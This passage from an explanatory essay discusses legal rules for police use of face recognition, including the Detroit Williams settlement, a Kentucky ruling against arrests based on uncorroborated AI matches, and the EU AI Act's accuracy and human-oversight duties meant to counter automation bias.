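American courts and settlements have mostly dealt with what police must do after a face recognition match, rather than what information they must receive about it. According to the ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*, the 2024 settlement in Williams's case requires Detroit police to have independent and reliable evidence linking a suspect to the crime before they make an arrest based on face recognition. It also requires training and an audit of every case since 2017 in which the department used face recognition to obtain an arrest warrant. The audit could reveal errors that never led to a lawsuit.

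In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky allowed Osorio's lawsuit to proceed. He ruled that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", as ID Tech reports.

Like the airline rule on collision warnings, these rules remove the need to weigh the tool's error rate in each case. Their weakness is that someone has to decide what counts as independent evidence. According to the ACLU, Detroit and Indiana now prohibit arrests based only on a match and a photo line-up, so a line-up choice like the contractor's is no longer enough to confirm a match.

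The European Union's AI Act comes closer to requiring numbers. Its strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, which include face searches, some risk scores used by police and software that ranks job applicants. Article 13 requires developers to state such a system's level of accuracy in its instructions for use. Article 14 requires them to supply the system in a way that lets the people overseeing it stay aware of automation bias, which the Act names. For a face search, at least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can exempt the police from this requirement as disproportionate. A 2026 amendment postponed these duties until December 2027 for the systems just described, and until August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

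The duty to promote awareness has some support from Skitka's second experiment, where teaching students about typical errors reduced commission errors but not omission errors. The duty to state accuracy may help reviewers less than it appears to, because the instructions go to the organisation that uses the tool, and an officer may never read them. The developer also measures accuracy on test data, without knowing how often a particular force's suspects are in the force's database or how poor its photographs are. A force that wants to tell its officers how often a lead is right will still have to follow up its own leads, as Michigan has begun to do.
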